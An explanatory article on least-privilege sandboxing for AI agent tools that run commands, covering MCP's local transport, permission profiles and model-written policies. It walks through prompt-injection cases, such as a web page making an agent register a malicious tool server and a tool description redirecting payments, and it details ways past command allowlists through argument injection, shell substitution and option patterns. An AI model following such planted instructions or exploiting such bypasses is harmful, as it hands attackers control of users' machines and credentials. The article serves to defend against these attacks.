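# Least-privilege sandboxing for AI agent tools that run commands on a host

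## How a tool call becomes a process on the host

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for a named operation, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is returned as text that the model uses to produce its next request. Many tools run commands on a computer, for example to search files, compile code or check whether a service is up. The host is that computer, including its operating system, files and accounts.

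Least-privilege sandboxing means giving each command a tool runs only the access its job requires and having the operating system refuse the rest. By default, a program that starts another program passes on nearly all of its own rights, however small the new program's job. A bug in a harmless-looking tool can therefore give an attacker access to everything the surrounding software can reach.

### One call, step by step

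A hypothetical tool, `disk_usage`, reports how much space a directory takes up. The model receives the tool's name, a description and a list of its arguments. To get the size of the log directory, it outputs a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and one argument. Nothing has run at this point, because the model produces only text and another program has to act on it.

That program is the client, which runs the model's loop. It forwards the request to the tool server, the program that receives tool calls and executes them. A common standard for the link between them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When both programs run on the same machine, the specification of Model Context Protocol has the client write each request as a single line of JSON, a plain-text data format, to the server's standard input. Leaving out some metadata,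 and broken over two lines for reading, the request looks like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "disk_usage", "arguments": {"path": "/var/log"}}}
```

The server parses the line, finds the function registered under `disk_usage` and passes it the path. The function needs to run the standard Unix program `du`. On Linux, this traditionally takes two requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. `fork` copies the server's process to create a child process, and `execve` replaces the program inside the child with `du`. `du` prints the disk usage, the server wraps that output in a JSON reply, and the client adds the text to the model's next input.

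The kernel enforces access rights for every process, granting or refusing each request based only on the process's user ID and a few other attributes. It has no record of the model or of the tool's name or description.

### What the child inherits

Because the child begins as a copy of the server, it begins with the server's rights and, most importantly, its user identity. In an example from Bishop's *UNIX Security* (1996), a user called holly runs a program file that belongs to a user called matt, and the resulting process acts as holly. A process takes the identity of the user who starts the program, unless the file has a special "setuid" mark, which makes it run with its owner's rights. If a developer starts a tool server from an ordinary login, `du` can open, change or delete any file the developer can, including private SSH keys.

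The process also inherits group memberships, which can grant more access than they appear to. On a typical Linux machine, membership in the group that controls Docker, a program for managing containers, effectively grants administrator rights.

Environment variables are named text values that programs use for configuration, and developers often keep API keys and database passwords in them. A child process usually receives all of its parent's variables, but the code that launches it can change that. ExMCP, an MCP library for the Elixir programming language, passes a short list of variables by default when it starts a server, and copies the whole environment only when the developer requests it.

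A child process can also inherit open files, which are easier to overlook. The kernel checks permission only when a process opens a file, so a child that inherits an open database file can read it even if the child could not have opened it itself. Python's standard library guards against this by closing all but the three standard streams before a child starts, but not every language does. The child also starts in the server's working directory. Programs such as Git and npm read configuration from the directory they start in, so an attacker who can write there may be able to change what an approved command does.

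The child process also shares the server's network, so it can connect to services on the host that accept connections from any local process. On a rented cloud machine, it can often reach the provider's metadata service, an internal address from which software fetches credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists both as targets for an attacker who can make a client send requests. A hostile child process can send those requests itself.

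The phrase "low-privilege tool" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the tool's job is modest or that its process can do little. `disk_usage` has a modest job, measuring a directory, but under a developer's login its process can do nearly everything the developer can. Only limits on the process constrain an attacker, who has no reason to stick to the job. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, a list of flaws the security company found in AI products, describes one in LangFlow, an application for building AI workflows. An outsider could fetch an access token from a public address, register a new tool server and so run any command "with the privileges of the LangFlow process". The entries for LiteLLM, Agent Zero and several others use the same phrase, and the damage was the same even though these products do quite different jobs.

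### Three sources of harm

A tool's process can do harm even without an attacker. Models misread tasks and pick wrong arguments, and Red Hat points out that a model may judge an action appropriate when the user never intended it. If the tool deletes files, one such error is enough to cause damage.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that the model reads, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. OX Security documented a severe case in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. When version 1.9544.26 processed a web page that an attacker controlled, instructions hidden in the page could make the agent register a malicious tool server in the local MCP configuration. The server then ran the attacker's commands, and the user did not have to approve any of these steps.

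The remaining source is a bug in the tool server, which can cause harm even when the model behaves correctly. Suppose `disk_usage` inserts the path into a line of text and passes it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A semicolon in the path ends the first command, so whoever supplied the path can add a second command after it. This is command injection, in which input meant as data changes which command runs. Red Hat calls it a classic risk, and it long predates language models.

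The three can combine, since a hostile web page may induce the model to send exactly the path that triggers the bug. Better training may make a model err less and resist more injections, but it doesn't fix the server's string handling, and a bug-free server will still carry out a well-formed request to delete the wrong directory. Limiting what the process can reach caps the damage in all of these cases, which is the main argument for putting effort there.

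### The confused deputy

In the Windsurf case, the attacker had no account on the victim's machine and did the damage by using the rights of the victim's own software. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its rights on their behalf.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy about an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

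Hardy's account is most useful for explaining why some repairs would not have worked. The compiler could not reject every output file in another directory, because users had good reasons to write to other directories. It could not reject every file in the system directory, because some users had legitimate access to it. A check for the billing file would not have helped much, because there were other sensitive files beside it and more would be added. The output code was correct until the operators added the permission. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own installation, and no way to specify which one to use.

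A tool server is in much the same position. It has the rights of the account it runs under, and the requests it acts on may originate from the user, a model's mistake or a paragraph on a web page. *Why MCP security is different* adds that the protocol does not by itself identify which user started a request. On the local link, the metadata the specification attaches to each request covers the protocol version, the client program and its capabilities. None of this would help a server distinguish a user's instruction from one planted in a document.

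Hardy wanted to rebuild operating systems around capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorize access to it. A program would then have to present the right token for each purpose. Mainstream systems did not adopt this design, so the practical approach on them is a blunter one, which is to give the deputy little authority to misuse.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle covers a model's mistakes as well as a hostile web page. An outsider can also check whether a tool follows it. For example, `du` only needs to read one directory tree, so it should not have a network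 connection, an API key or write access.

### Checks before launch and limits after it

Software can apply least privilege before a process starts or while it runs. A check before launch decides whether to start the process, for example by validating the path, comparing the program with an allowlist, or asking the user to approve the command. The check can't restrict the process once it is running. Limits enforced by the kernel apply for as long as the process runs. Each time the process tries to open a file or make a connection, the kernel checks whether the process has the right to do so, whatever code the process is running by then.

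A check works only if its author anticipated the bad request. OX Security got around the allowlists of two products by passing a permitted program an argument that made it run something else. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned, in a passage that *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reprints, that even in systems built for security, flaws open paths around the intended restrictions, and that no complete method exists for excluding them. A kernel limit doesn't require the designer to predict the path. But kernels have flaws too, and a limit can't take intent into account. If a tool's job is to delete files in one directory, the kernel will let it delete the wrong file there, and only a check or a human can catch that.

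MCP's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact, untruncated command and obtain explicit approval. It recommends, but does not require, that the client run the server in a sandbox with minimal default privileges.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

The `disk_usage` example began with a tool server already running. In MCP's local transport, called stdio after "standard input/output", the client starts the server as its child process. Cantina, a security firm, reproduces the launch settings in MCP's official Python development kit, which are a `command`, a list of arguments and an optional set of environment variables. The client runs whatever `command` names, and the server inherits from the client much as `du` inherits from the server.

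This design came under public dispute in April 2026, when OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called it a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the official kits for every supported language. The kits don't check that the command starts an MCP server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the finding, *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, a malicious command produces an error message only after it has run. OX estimated the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Its researchers executed commands on six live commercial platforms.

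The download figure measures how widely the code has spread, not how many installations an attacker can exploit. An installation is at risk if someone untrusted can influence the `command` field, so OX's list of products where this was possible is better evidence. DocsGPT, for example, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its server accepted a request that an attacker had edited to specify stdio and a command.

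Anthropic did not accept that the transport was at fault. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post sharply critical of the company, Anthropic told OX that launching the command is an explicit part of how such servers work and said, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic added that cleaning up untrusted input is the developer's job. LangChain and FastMCP, which make widely used agent software, responded similarly. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) says the main argument for the design is flexibility, since a universal standard should avoid strict limits on what developers can execute. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives a more technical reason: the development kit cannot protect the client from a malicious server, because the server can already execute code once it has been started.

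This position has considerable merit. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) accepts that the flaws in individual products are real but lists many older developer tools that also run commands from configuration files, including Git, npm and Jupyter notebooks. Some ask for less confirmation than MCP clients do. Hirschberg sees one change: those tools assume a human reviews the file before anything runs, but an agent can now write the file itself after reading a poisoned web page. (Hirschberg co-founded a security company, and OX sells protection against the flaw it reported, so neither is disinterested.) SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* argues against Anthropic, agreeing that developers should be responsible for what they build but noting that the number of successful compromises shows how often they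 fail to do it safely.

The two positions differ on who should act. OX says the maintainers of the shared code should, because one change there would reach every product downstream. Its proposals, as flyingpenguin lists them, include launching only from a declared manifest, blocking high-risk programs by default, requiring an explicit "dangerous mode" setting and verifying servers in marketplaces. These would stop many hostile launches, but they are all checks before launch, so an approved server with a bug in `disk_usage` would still run with the client's full rights. SecurityWeek's version of the list also includes protocol-level sandboxing, which could address that.

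Anthropic's position is that whoever builds and deploys the software is responsible for confining it. MCP's security policy states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that deployments which run servers at reduced privilege must enforce the isolation themselves. The large revision of the protocol released on 28 July 2026 has not reduced that responsibility. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it moves enforcement further from the protocol towards endpoints and developers. Anyone who runs a local tool server today therefore has to supply the limits, and OX's advice to users includes running such services inside a sandbox.

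Some vendors rejected OX's reports because their products already ran the commands inside an isolated environment such as a Docker container. OX conceded that this kept an intruder away from other users' data, but said the intruder could still mine cryptocurrency, use the service as a proxy and get free computing time. These abuses are a nuisance, but much less serious than losing control of the host.

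## Deciding what each operation may do

An operating system can block almost anything a process tries to do, but someone first has to decide what to block. A permission profile records that decision for one operation. It lists the program, its permitted arguments, the files it may read and write, its network destinations, its credentials, the user it runs as, and its limits on time, memory and output. The person writing the profile starts with every field empty and adds an entry only if the tool can't do its job without it.

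### A profile for one tool

A hypothetical tool, `commit_history`, reports the latest commits in one Git repository. Its profile could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Executable | `/usr/bin/git` |
| Arguments fixed by the developer | `--no-pager -c safe.directory=/srv/repos/shop -C /srv/repos/shop log --no-show-signature`, plus an output format |
| Arguments from the model | `count`, a whole number from 1 to 200 |
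| Files read | `/srv/repos/shop`, Git's own program files and libraries |
| Files written | None |
| Network destinations | None |
| Credentials | None |
| User identity | `history`, an account that owns no files and cannot log in |
| Time | 10 seconds |
| Memory | 512 MB |
| Output | 64 KB |

The executable needs a full path, because a bare `git` runs whichever program of that name comes first in the server's search path. The arguments matter as much as the program. `git log` normally only reads, but its `--output` option writes the result to a file, so a model that can add options could overwrite files.

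The tool needs no credentials because the repository is local. If users also want the newest commits from a remote server, the developer should make fetching a separate tool, so that only that tool has a key and a network connection. The developer sets the last three limits by measuring the tool's use on the largest repository it will serve and adding some margin. The Linux kernel has more than a million commits, so without a limit its history would be too long for the model's input.

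Authors can borrow wording for the fields from *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Android's and macOS's permission systems into a list of capabilities for MCP servers. Entries such as "read files" or "outgoing network access" are deliberately general, and the user supplies the actual directory or address when the server runs. One developer who reviewed a draft wanted the right to read environment variables limited to the ones the server used.

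There may be more than one minimal profile. `commit_history` could instead query a code-hosting service, which would require a network connection and a token but no local files, so neither version's rights include all of the other's. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services and found no unique minimum for 29.8–33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of Google ones. The competing permission sets always authorised different operations, so whoever writes the profile has to choose which risk to accept. For `commit_history`, the local version is safer because a hijacked process without a network connection has no direct way to send data out.

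### Deriving the entries

One way to fill in a profile is to read the tool's source code and note every file it opens, program it starts and address it contacts. This covers branches that rarely run, but it misses what happens inside other programs. For example, `commit_history` runs `git log`, and a repository's configuration can turn on signature checking in `git log` and choose the program that does it. Git may therefore start a program that doesn't appear in the tool's source. The `--no-show-signature` argument in the profile prevents this.

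Code can also hide what it does. Bühler and colleagues reproduce a malicious Google Maps server whose source contains the proper address, `maps.googleapis.com`. When the server runs, it builds a different address from character codes, which a reader who only searches the source for addresses would miss.

The other way is to record a run. On Linux, `strace` logs the requests a process makes to the kernel and can do the same for its child processes, including Git. Researchers have built similar recorders for MCP servers. The recorder in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) runs servers in a container, logs their execution and intercepts their outgoing web requests. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) builds a profile of a tool's capabilities from a controlled run.

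A recording shows only what happened during the run. If every test uses a healthy, complete repository, the log won't show that Git contacts a remote server when a partial copy lacks an object it needs, or that a tool writes a crash report when it finds damaged data. A recording made under the developer's own account also won't reveal the need for `safe.directory`. Git refuses to open a repository that belongs to another user unless this setting marks it as safe, so the problem appears only once the tool runs as `history`. Test runs should therefore use the final account and include deliberate failures, such as a missing directory, a corrupted object and a full disk.

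Recordings also pick up access that the job doesn't require, such as Git reading the developer's personal settings. One remedy is to remove permissions one at a time and see what breaks. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this for the instruction files that coding agents read in a repository. A model translates the permissions requested in those files into a formal list, then the software removes one entry and runs the task again in a sandbox restricted to the remaining permissions. If the results still pass the functional tests, the removed permission was unnecessary for that task, though another task might need it. Removing entries one at a time can also mislead when either of two permissions would be enough, since each looks unnecessary while the other is present.

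A missing permission makes the tool fail, and someone can then examine the refusal and decide whether to allow the call, but an unnecessary permission causes no symptoms until an attacker uses it. So for rare code paths, it is usually better to let the call fail than to add a broad permission in advance.

### Agent, session, tool or call

The same profile can give more or less protection depending on what it covers. Suppose an agent has three tools: `commit_history`; `fetch_page`, which downloads web pages; and `deploy`, which holds a key to a production server. Suppose also that an attacker has taken over the process that runs `fetch_page`.

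If one profile covers the whole agent, it must allow everything that any of the three tools needs. The attacker can then read the repository and the deployment key and send both out through the connection that `fetch_page` needs. Nvidia's NemoClaw uses a single profile in this way, running the entire agent inside a sandbox. The test framework in *Permission Denied* (2026) does too, restricting network, files and privilege for every process in a coding agent's environment.

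Such a wide boundary has the advantage of covering every tool. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares NemoClaw with IronClaw, an agent that confines individual tools in a restricted runtime. IronClaw confines only the tools it calls directly, so tools it reaches through an MCP server run unconfined.

A profile can instead cover one session, meaning the work on a single task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a temporary agent for each task, giving it only the data that task requires and discarding it afterwards. If the task is to compare a web page with recent commits, the deployment key need not be present. The attacker can still reach the repository, because both tools belong to the session, but loses that access when the task ends. Anything the process left in shared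 files would remain. A session-wide policy also gives every helper agent the same rights. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this by reducing the authority passed to each one.

With a profile per tool, the hijacked `fetch_page` can reach the web but not the repository or the key. If its process keeps running between calls, it may still hold data from its own earlier calls. This protection also requires each tool to run in a separate process. Bühler and colleagues attach their profiles to whole MCP servers, so tools on the same server have the same rights.

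Tools that run in separate processes can still influence each other through the model. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put the output of different tools into one context, where text from one tool can affect the next call. Bühler and colleagues tested a server for telling the time whose description included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server. Their sandbox could not stop the attack because the transfer itself was permitted.

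The narrowest profile covers a single call. `fetch_page` could then contact only the site named in that request, and a fresh process would contain nothing from earlier requests. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes such a design, in which every call starts from a copy of the tool that holds no data. Tools therefore lose any state they keep only in memory. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a lighter design, in which a long-running server runs each call in a child process confined by that tool's policy.

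For tools that run commands, a sensible default is to write one profile per tool and fill in specific values, such as the site, at each call. A looser limit on the whole agent then covers any tool without a profile.

### The objection that needs are unknown

All this assumes that someone can know a tool's needs in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why that is doubtful for agents. A phone app's developer knows what it does, and others can analyse its code, but an agent's model in effect composes a new program for each request it gets in ordinary language. An agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, needs write access to one comment box, and no longer needs it if the user then asks for a summary of the issue. Nobody could have written a policy for either request before hearing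 it, and by the second request the model may already have read hostile text.

The objection holds for the agent as a whole, because the model can act as any program, but it is much weaker for individual tools. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tool in *SoK* as a basic operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making of its own, and list permission per tool as the way to govern it. Like the phone app, the `commit_history` tool has a fixed function. It always runs `git log` with a number and reads one repository, whether the model is writing release notes, looking for a bug or following an attacker's instructions.

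The reply fails for a general shell tool, which runs any command the model writes, so its needs are as open-ended as the agent's. The same applies to a tool that executes Python code and, to a lesser degree, to one that controls a browser through clicks and keystrokes. A profile for such a tool can only confine it to a workspace, such as one project directory with no network access and no keys, and anything inside that workspace is still at risk.

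Stable needs also don't show that a particular call is appropriate. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that must raise a standing rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. An attacker has injected instructions into the notice to use the same tool to redirect a different payment to the attacker. A profile that permits the tool by name can't distinguish the two calls, so a policy must restrict the tool's arguments according to the task. Several research groups now have models write such policies.

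### Policies written by a model

The easier version of the problem is to have a model profile a fixed tool from its source code. Bühler and colleagues did this for 296 popular MCP servers. One model wrote five drafts of each server's profile, and a second model checked the code and merged them. The researchers sent 96 of the profiles to the servers' developers. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on the 21 developers who gave a verdict, of whom 17 accepted the profile as correct and 4 rejected it. Another 4 were still discussing theirs, and the rest never replied.

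A comparison with handwritten profiles for 48 servers gives firmer evidence. The model agreed with the human author on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions about capabilities, or 96.5%. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because most servers obviously don't need most capabilities. The model's profile contained at least one discrepancy for 20 of the 48 servers. Most discrepancies were capabilities the model left out, which would make a server fail rather than expose it. The model's profiles are good enough as first drafts for a developer to review.

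Models do worse when they have to infer permissions from a task. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026), Yan, Weng and colleagues gave models 120 terminal tasks and asked which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Leading models often left out permissions the task required while granting sensitive ones it did not. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of error more consistently. Simulating the task first to list everything it might need, then auditing each entry, raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict.

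*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea while an agent is working. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software checks every call against those rules. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted injections, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy without later updates reduced it to 2.5%.

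A defence can have a low attack success rate and still grant unnecessary permissions that no attacker happened to try. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on thousands of calls that the AgentDojo tasks did not need. They scored each defence by the share of these calls it would allow, from 0 for none to 1 for all, with the most harmful calls weighted 27 times as heavily as the mildest. A list of permitted tool names scored 0.36, and rules with the exact correct arguments scored 0.002. Progent, with Anthropic's Sonnet-5 writing its policies, scored 0.10 but allowed every required call in only 70 of 92 tasks. In the rent example, it would have let the agent set the payment to 0.01.

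The policies also varied between identical runs. Progent's overall score barely changed, but its decisions on individual calls differed in roughly 5–8% of cases, so a developer's review of one policy does not cover the policy from the next run.

A greater danger is that a prompt-injected model writes its own permissions. Agents often learn what access they need only by reading emails, files or web pages, any of which may contain an attacker's request for more access. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its policy during an update.

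Progent guards against unsafe policy updates with a solver, a program that compares the sets of calls two policies allow. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls beyond those the current policy *P* allows, or *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, where *A(P)* is the set of calls *P* allows. Any other update needs approval. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed it, so the burden on a user would be small.

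The guarantee depends on how carefully expansions are approved. In the run that produced the 1.0% figure, the software approved every expansion automatically, so the result reflects the model's policy writing more than the solver's guarantee. Careful human review reduced successful attacks to zero, but users are rarely that careful. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Tu and Tu instead trained a small model to use less authority, which cut excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79% of test runs. They conclude that such training does not replace sandboxing.

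Another safeguard is to keep untrusted text away from the policy writer. In *Authority Is Not a String*, a separate model call predicts the necessary files and commands from the user's request and the project's file list before the agent reads any of the files. This keeps out most untrusted text, but the file names in a downloaded project were also written by a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated request can itself be too broad.

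For a tool with a fixed function, a developer can avoid most of this by having a model draft the profile once, then reviewing the draft and storing it where the agent cannot write. An agent compromised by prompt injection can change any configuration it can write to, as in the Windsurf case.

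## Replacing free-form commands with fixed operations

The `commit_history` profile fixes the program and nearly all of its arguments, so the model supplies only a number. Many tool servers instead let the model write a whole command line, then decide from the text whether to run it. This is convenient because one tool covers every task, but the text of a command does not reliably show what it will do.

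### Why checking the text is not enough

When a server passes a line of text to a shell, the shell rewrites the line before running it. It replaces variables with their values and wildcards with matching file names. If the line contains another command inside backticks or `$(...)`, the shell runs that command and inserts its output. A checker that inspects the line beforehand has to predict the result, and an attacker can exploit any difference between the prediction and what the shell does.

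Versions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, before 2026.2.14 let programs such as `head` and `grep` run without approval as long as they only processed piped text and opened no files. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026), the checker looked for file names in the command as the model had written it. A shell then expanded the wildcards and variables, which turned harmless-looking words into file names, so the programs could read arbitrary local files. Users with the default settings were not exposed, because OpenClaw ran their commands in a sandbox.

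A server can avoid these differences by starting the program directly. The `execve` system call takes the program's path and a list of arguments as separate items, so a semicolon or a wildcard is just another character. The approved program can still start other programs, because many standard tools have options that name a helper program to run, for example to compress temporary files or display results. Argument injection is a bug in which an approved program receives options that make it do something unapproved, and it can happen without a shell.

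In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits used argument injection to run its own code through three popular agents, which it left unnamed because their makers were still handling the reports. One agent ran Go's test command without approval, and that command has an option for choosing the program that runs the tests. Another filtered the best-known dangerous options but missed some in Git and in a text-search tool, so Trail of Bits had Git write a file and the search tool execute it. Each attack needed only a single prompt, which an attacker could plant in a code comment or a repository.

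Such bugs make up a large part of the known flaws in MCP software. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 public vulnerability records and confirmed 24 as MCP flaws. Most involved command injection, remote code execution or path traversal (reaching files outside the intended directory). The sample is small and covers only flaws disclosed by February 2026.

### How command checks have failed

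The simplest way a command check can fail is by not running. mcp-shell is an MCP server meant to run shell commands securely, but versions 0.1.0 to 0.5.0 applied no checks unless the user supplied a configuration file, and the installation instructions omitted that step. A connected model could run any command as the user running the server, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55580* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

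The Docker version of mcp-shell did apply its checks, but its allowlist included the Bash shell. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55581* (2026), the checker compared only the first word of a command with the list, so a caller could use a Bash option to run any other command. The security firm SecureLayer7 argues in *CVE-2026-55580* that allowing an interpreter such as Bash or Python is equivalent to having no allowlist, because the interpreter will run any code it receives. The default list also included Git, which lets a caller define a shortcut that runs a shell command, a separate flaw recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-55582*. The container limited the damage because the attacker's commands ran inside it under an unprivileged account.

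Version 0.6.0 fixed all three flaws. It turned the checks on by default and required an explicit setting to run without them. It also removed shells from the default list and refused the Bash option. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55581* recommends keeping interpreters off the list rather than relying on that refusal. The new default list still contained `find`, which can start other programs through its options, so the server had to keep inspecting arguments.

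Up to version 0.54.0, the desktop agent OpenHuman checked the arguments of `find` and blocked two options that start a program, `-exec` and `-ok`, but it overlooked `-execdir` and `-okdir`, which do nearly the same thing. NVD's *CVE-2026-55743 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a second flaw. A shell command can begin by setting environment variables, and some of these tell Git which outside program to run. OpenHuman removed the settings before comparing the command with its allowlist, but then passed the complete line to the shell. The first stable version with a fix is 0.56.0. The NVD entry's description of the fix mentions only the `find` options, so users should check separately that the second flaw is fixed.

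cli-mcp-server failed because of the embedded commands described above, which programmers call command substitution. The server has an optional setting that permits shell operators such as pipes. With that setting on, versions up to 0.2.5 checked the visible commands against the allowlist but missed any command embedded in an argument. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85660* (2026) dates the disclosure to 4 September 2026. The advisory, VulnCheck's *cli-mcp-server 0.2.5 Command Allowlist Bypass via Shell Substitution*, names no fixed version, so the safe course is to leave the setting off.

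Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the most elaborate checks of these products. It ran commands such as `man`, `sort` and `sed` without asking for approval because they normally only read data, and it matched each command line against patterns meant to catch the exceptions. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, RyotaK (2026) reported eight ways around these checks, tracked together as CVE-2025-66032. Some relied on omissions in the patterns. For example, the pattern for `sort` blocked the option that writes to a file but not the one that names a compression program for `sort` to run.

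Other bypasses relied on how programs interpret their arguments. Git accepts shortened option names, so a pattern that looked for the full name missed the abbreviation. Only some options of `xargs`, which builds and runs other commands, take a value. The pattern allowed any option to take one, so it could treat the program that `xargs` would run as an option's value. `sed` can run a command without any dangerous option, because its editing language includes an instruction to do so. In version 1.0.93, Anthropic fixed the flaws by replacing the blocklist with an allowlist.

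Lists of forbidden commands depend even more on their authors' foresight. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 such lists written for agents in GitHub projects. One list blocked six commands that print a file, including `cat` and `grep`, to protect files of passwords and settings. It left out `cp` and `diff`, which can also print a file.

To find these gaps on a large scale, Chen and Lin had a model propose ways each installed program might carry out one of seven file operations, such as reading, deleting or copying. They ran every proposal in a sandbox and checked its effect. For reading, they put unique text in a file and looked for it in the program's output. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked one way of doing it left another open. Closing the gaps would mean adding 217 commands on average.

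These percentages may overstate how many authors failed to do what they intended. Chen and Lin inferred each author's aim from the commands on the list, and someone who blocks `rm` may only want to prevent the most common accident. But an attacker who can read such a list can still get around it, and projects often publish their lists along with their code.

A better checker can narrow the gap. *CARE* (2026) describes one that examines a command's structure, the program it names and the paths it targets, on the premise that many unsafe commands show signs of danger before they run. This helps against a model's mistakes, but an attacker needs only one dangerous command without such signs. Pydantic, which makes a framework for building agents, has a shell tool with lists of allowed and denied commands, but Pydantic's *Shell* warns that the tool "is not a security boundary" and recommends a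 sandbox for untrusted commands.

### Letting the model choose an operation

It is safer for the model to send the name of an operation and a few values, and for the server to build the command from them. The Python code below does this for `commit_history` and a second hypothetical tool, `find_text`, which searches the same repository for a phrase.

```python
import subprocess

REPO = "/srv/repos/shop"
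ENV = {"LANG": "C.UTF-8",
       "GIT_CONFIG_NOSYSTEM": "1",
       "GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL": "/dev/null"}

def commit_history(count):
    if type(count) is not int or not 1 <= count <= 200:
        raise ValueError("count must be a whole number from 1 to 200")
    return ["/usr/bin/git", "--no-pager", "-c", "safe.directory=" + REPO,
            "-C", REPO, "log", "--no-show-signature",
            "--format=%h %as %s", "--max-count=" + str(count)]

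def find_text(text):
    if type(text) is not str or not 1 <= len(text) <= 100 \
            or not text.isprintable():
        raise ValueError("text must be 1 to 100 printable characters")
    return ["/usr/bin/grep", "-rnF", "--exclude-dir=.git", "--", text, REPO]

OPERATIONS = {"commit_history": commit_history, "find_text": find_text}

def run(name, arguments):
    argv = OPERATIONS[name](**arguments)
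    return subprocess.run(argv, shell=False, env=ENV, cwd="/",
                          stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
                          capture_output=True, timeout=10)
```

The `OPERATIONS` allowlist contains names the developer invented rather than programs, so a request for `bash` fails. Each function returns an array that begins with an absolute path, and `shell=False` makes Python pass the array to the kernel without a shell. Passing an argument that a function doesn't declare also causes an error.

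For `commit_history`, checking the type and range is enough, since a whole number from 1 to 200 cannot contain an option. `find_text` is harder to check because a search phrase can be almost anything, including text that starts with a hyphen. The `--` before the phrase marks the end of the options, so `grep` treats everything after it as ordinary text. Without `--`, a phrase could act as an option that makes `grep` read another file.

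The third attack by Trail of Bits exploited this omission in an agent that already had a separate function for each tool. The function for `fd`, a program that finds files, added the model's search term directly to the command's arguments. A search term written as an option made `fd` run Python on a file the agent had just created. Trail of Bits considers separate functions much better than a list of safe commands but still less safe than a sandbox.

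The `--` marker doesn't always work. Git uses `--` to separate file paths from the names of branches and commits, so a tool that accepts a branch name needs `--end-of-options` instead. Some programs have no such marker. A marker also can't help when the value is itself a script, as with `sed`, so the server shouldn't let the model write such a value.

The code starts with an empty environment and adds three variables. One sets the language and character encoding, and the other two make Git ignore the machine's and user's settings files. API keys in the server's environment therefore don't reach the child process, and the model can't set the variables behind the OpenHuman flaw. This protects against accidental leaks more than against a hostile program. Pydantic also passes only a few variables to local commands by default, but warns that a command can still read the parent process's environment.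 Preventing that requires a different user account or a sandbox.

In a release after the version 0.6.0 fixes, the developer of mcp-shell adopted this approach and stopped checking command strings altogether. The documentation, *MCP Shell*, lists separate tools for reading files, searching them and inspecting Git history, and the server builds every argument array itself. It rejects branch names that start with a hyphen and turns off several Git features that can start other programs. If an old configuration file contains a list of allowed or blocked commands, the server refuses to start, so an operator can't keep relying on a list that no longer has any effect.

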